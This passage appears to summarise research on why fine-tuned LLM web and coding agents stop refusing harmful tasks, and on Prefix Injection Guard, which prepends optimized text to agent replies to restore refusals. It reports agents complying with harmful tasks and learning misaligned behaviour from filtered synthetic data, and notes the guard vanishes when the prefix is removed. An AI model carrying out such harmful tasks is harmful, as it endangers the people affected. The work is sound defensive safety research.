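Fine-tuning likely reduces refusals by changing how the agent begins its reply. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks started with "I cannot". The demonstrations always go straight to the task, so training on them makes such openings less likely. Forcing the fine-tuned web agent to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful task, but also reduced its success on ordinary web tasks from 22% to 10%.

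Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), adds text to the start of the agent's replies. To find that text, a language model proposes five candidates per round, and the researchers score each one by how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how many harmful tasks it refuses. The model draws on the best candidates to propose the next five, and after 20 rounds PING uses the highest-scoring candidate. On average, this raised refusals by 68 points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about two points.

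On the web tasks, Llama's refusal rate was 79% with a prefix at the start of its reply, compared with 14% with optimized text at the end of the user's prompt. PING was less effective for Llama's coding agent, which refused only 36% of harmful tasks even with the prefix. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised this to 39%. PING leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the prefix.

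Removing harmful examples from the training data is not enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that agents still learned misaligned behaviour from synthetic data after the harmful actions had been filtered out. Models trained on harmless agent data also lost about as much on general safety tests as the other models, although only some of the models misbehaved as agents. Adding demonstrations of refusal might work better. Lv and colleagues' tool-using agents learned from such demonstrations to decline impossible tasks, but Hahm and colleagues did not test whether they would restore refusals of harmful tasks.
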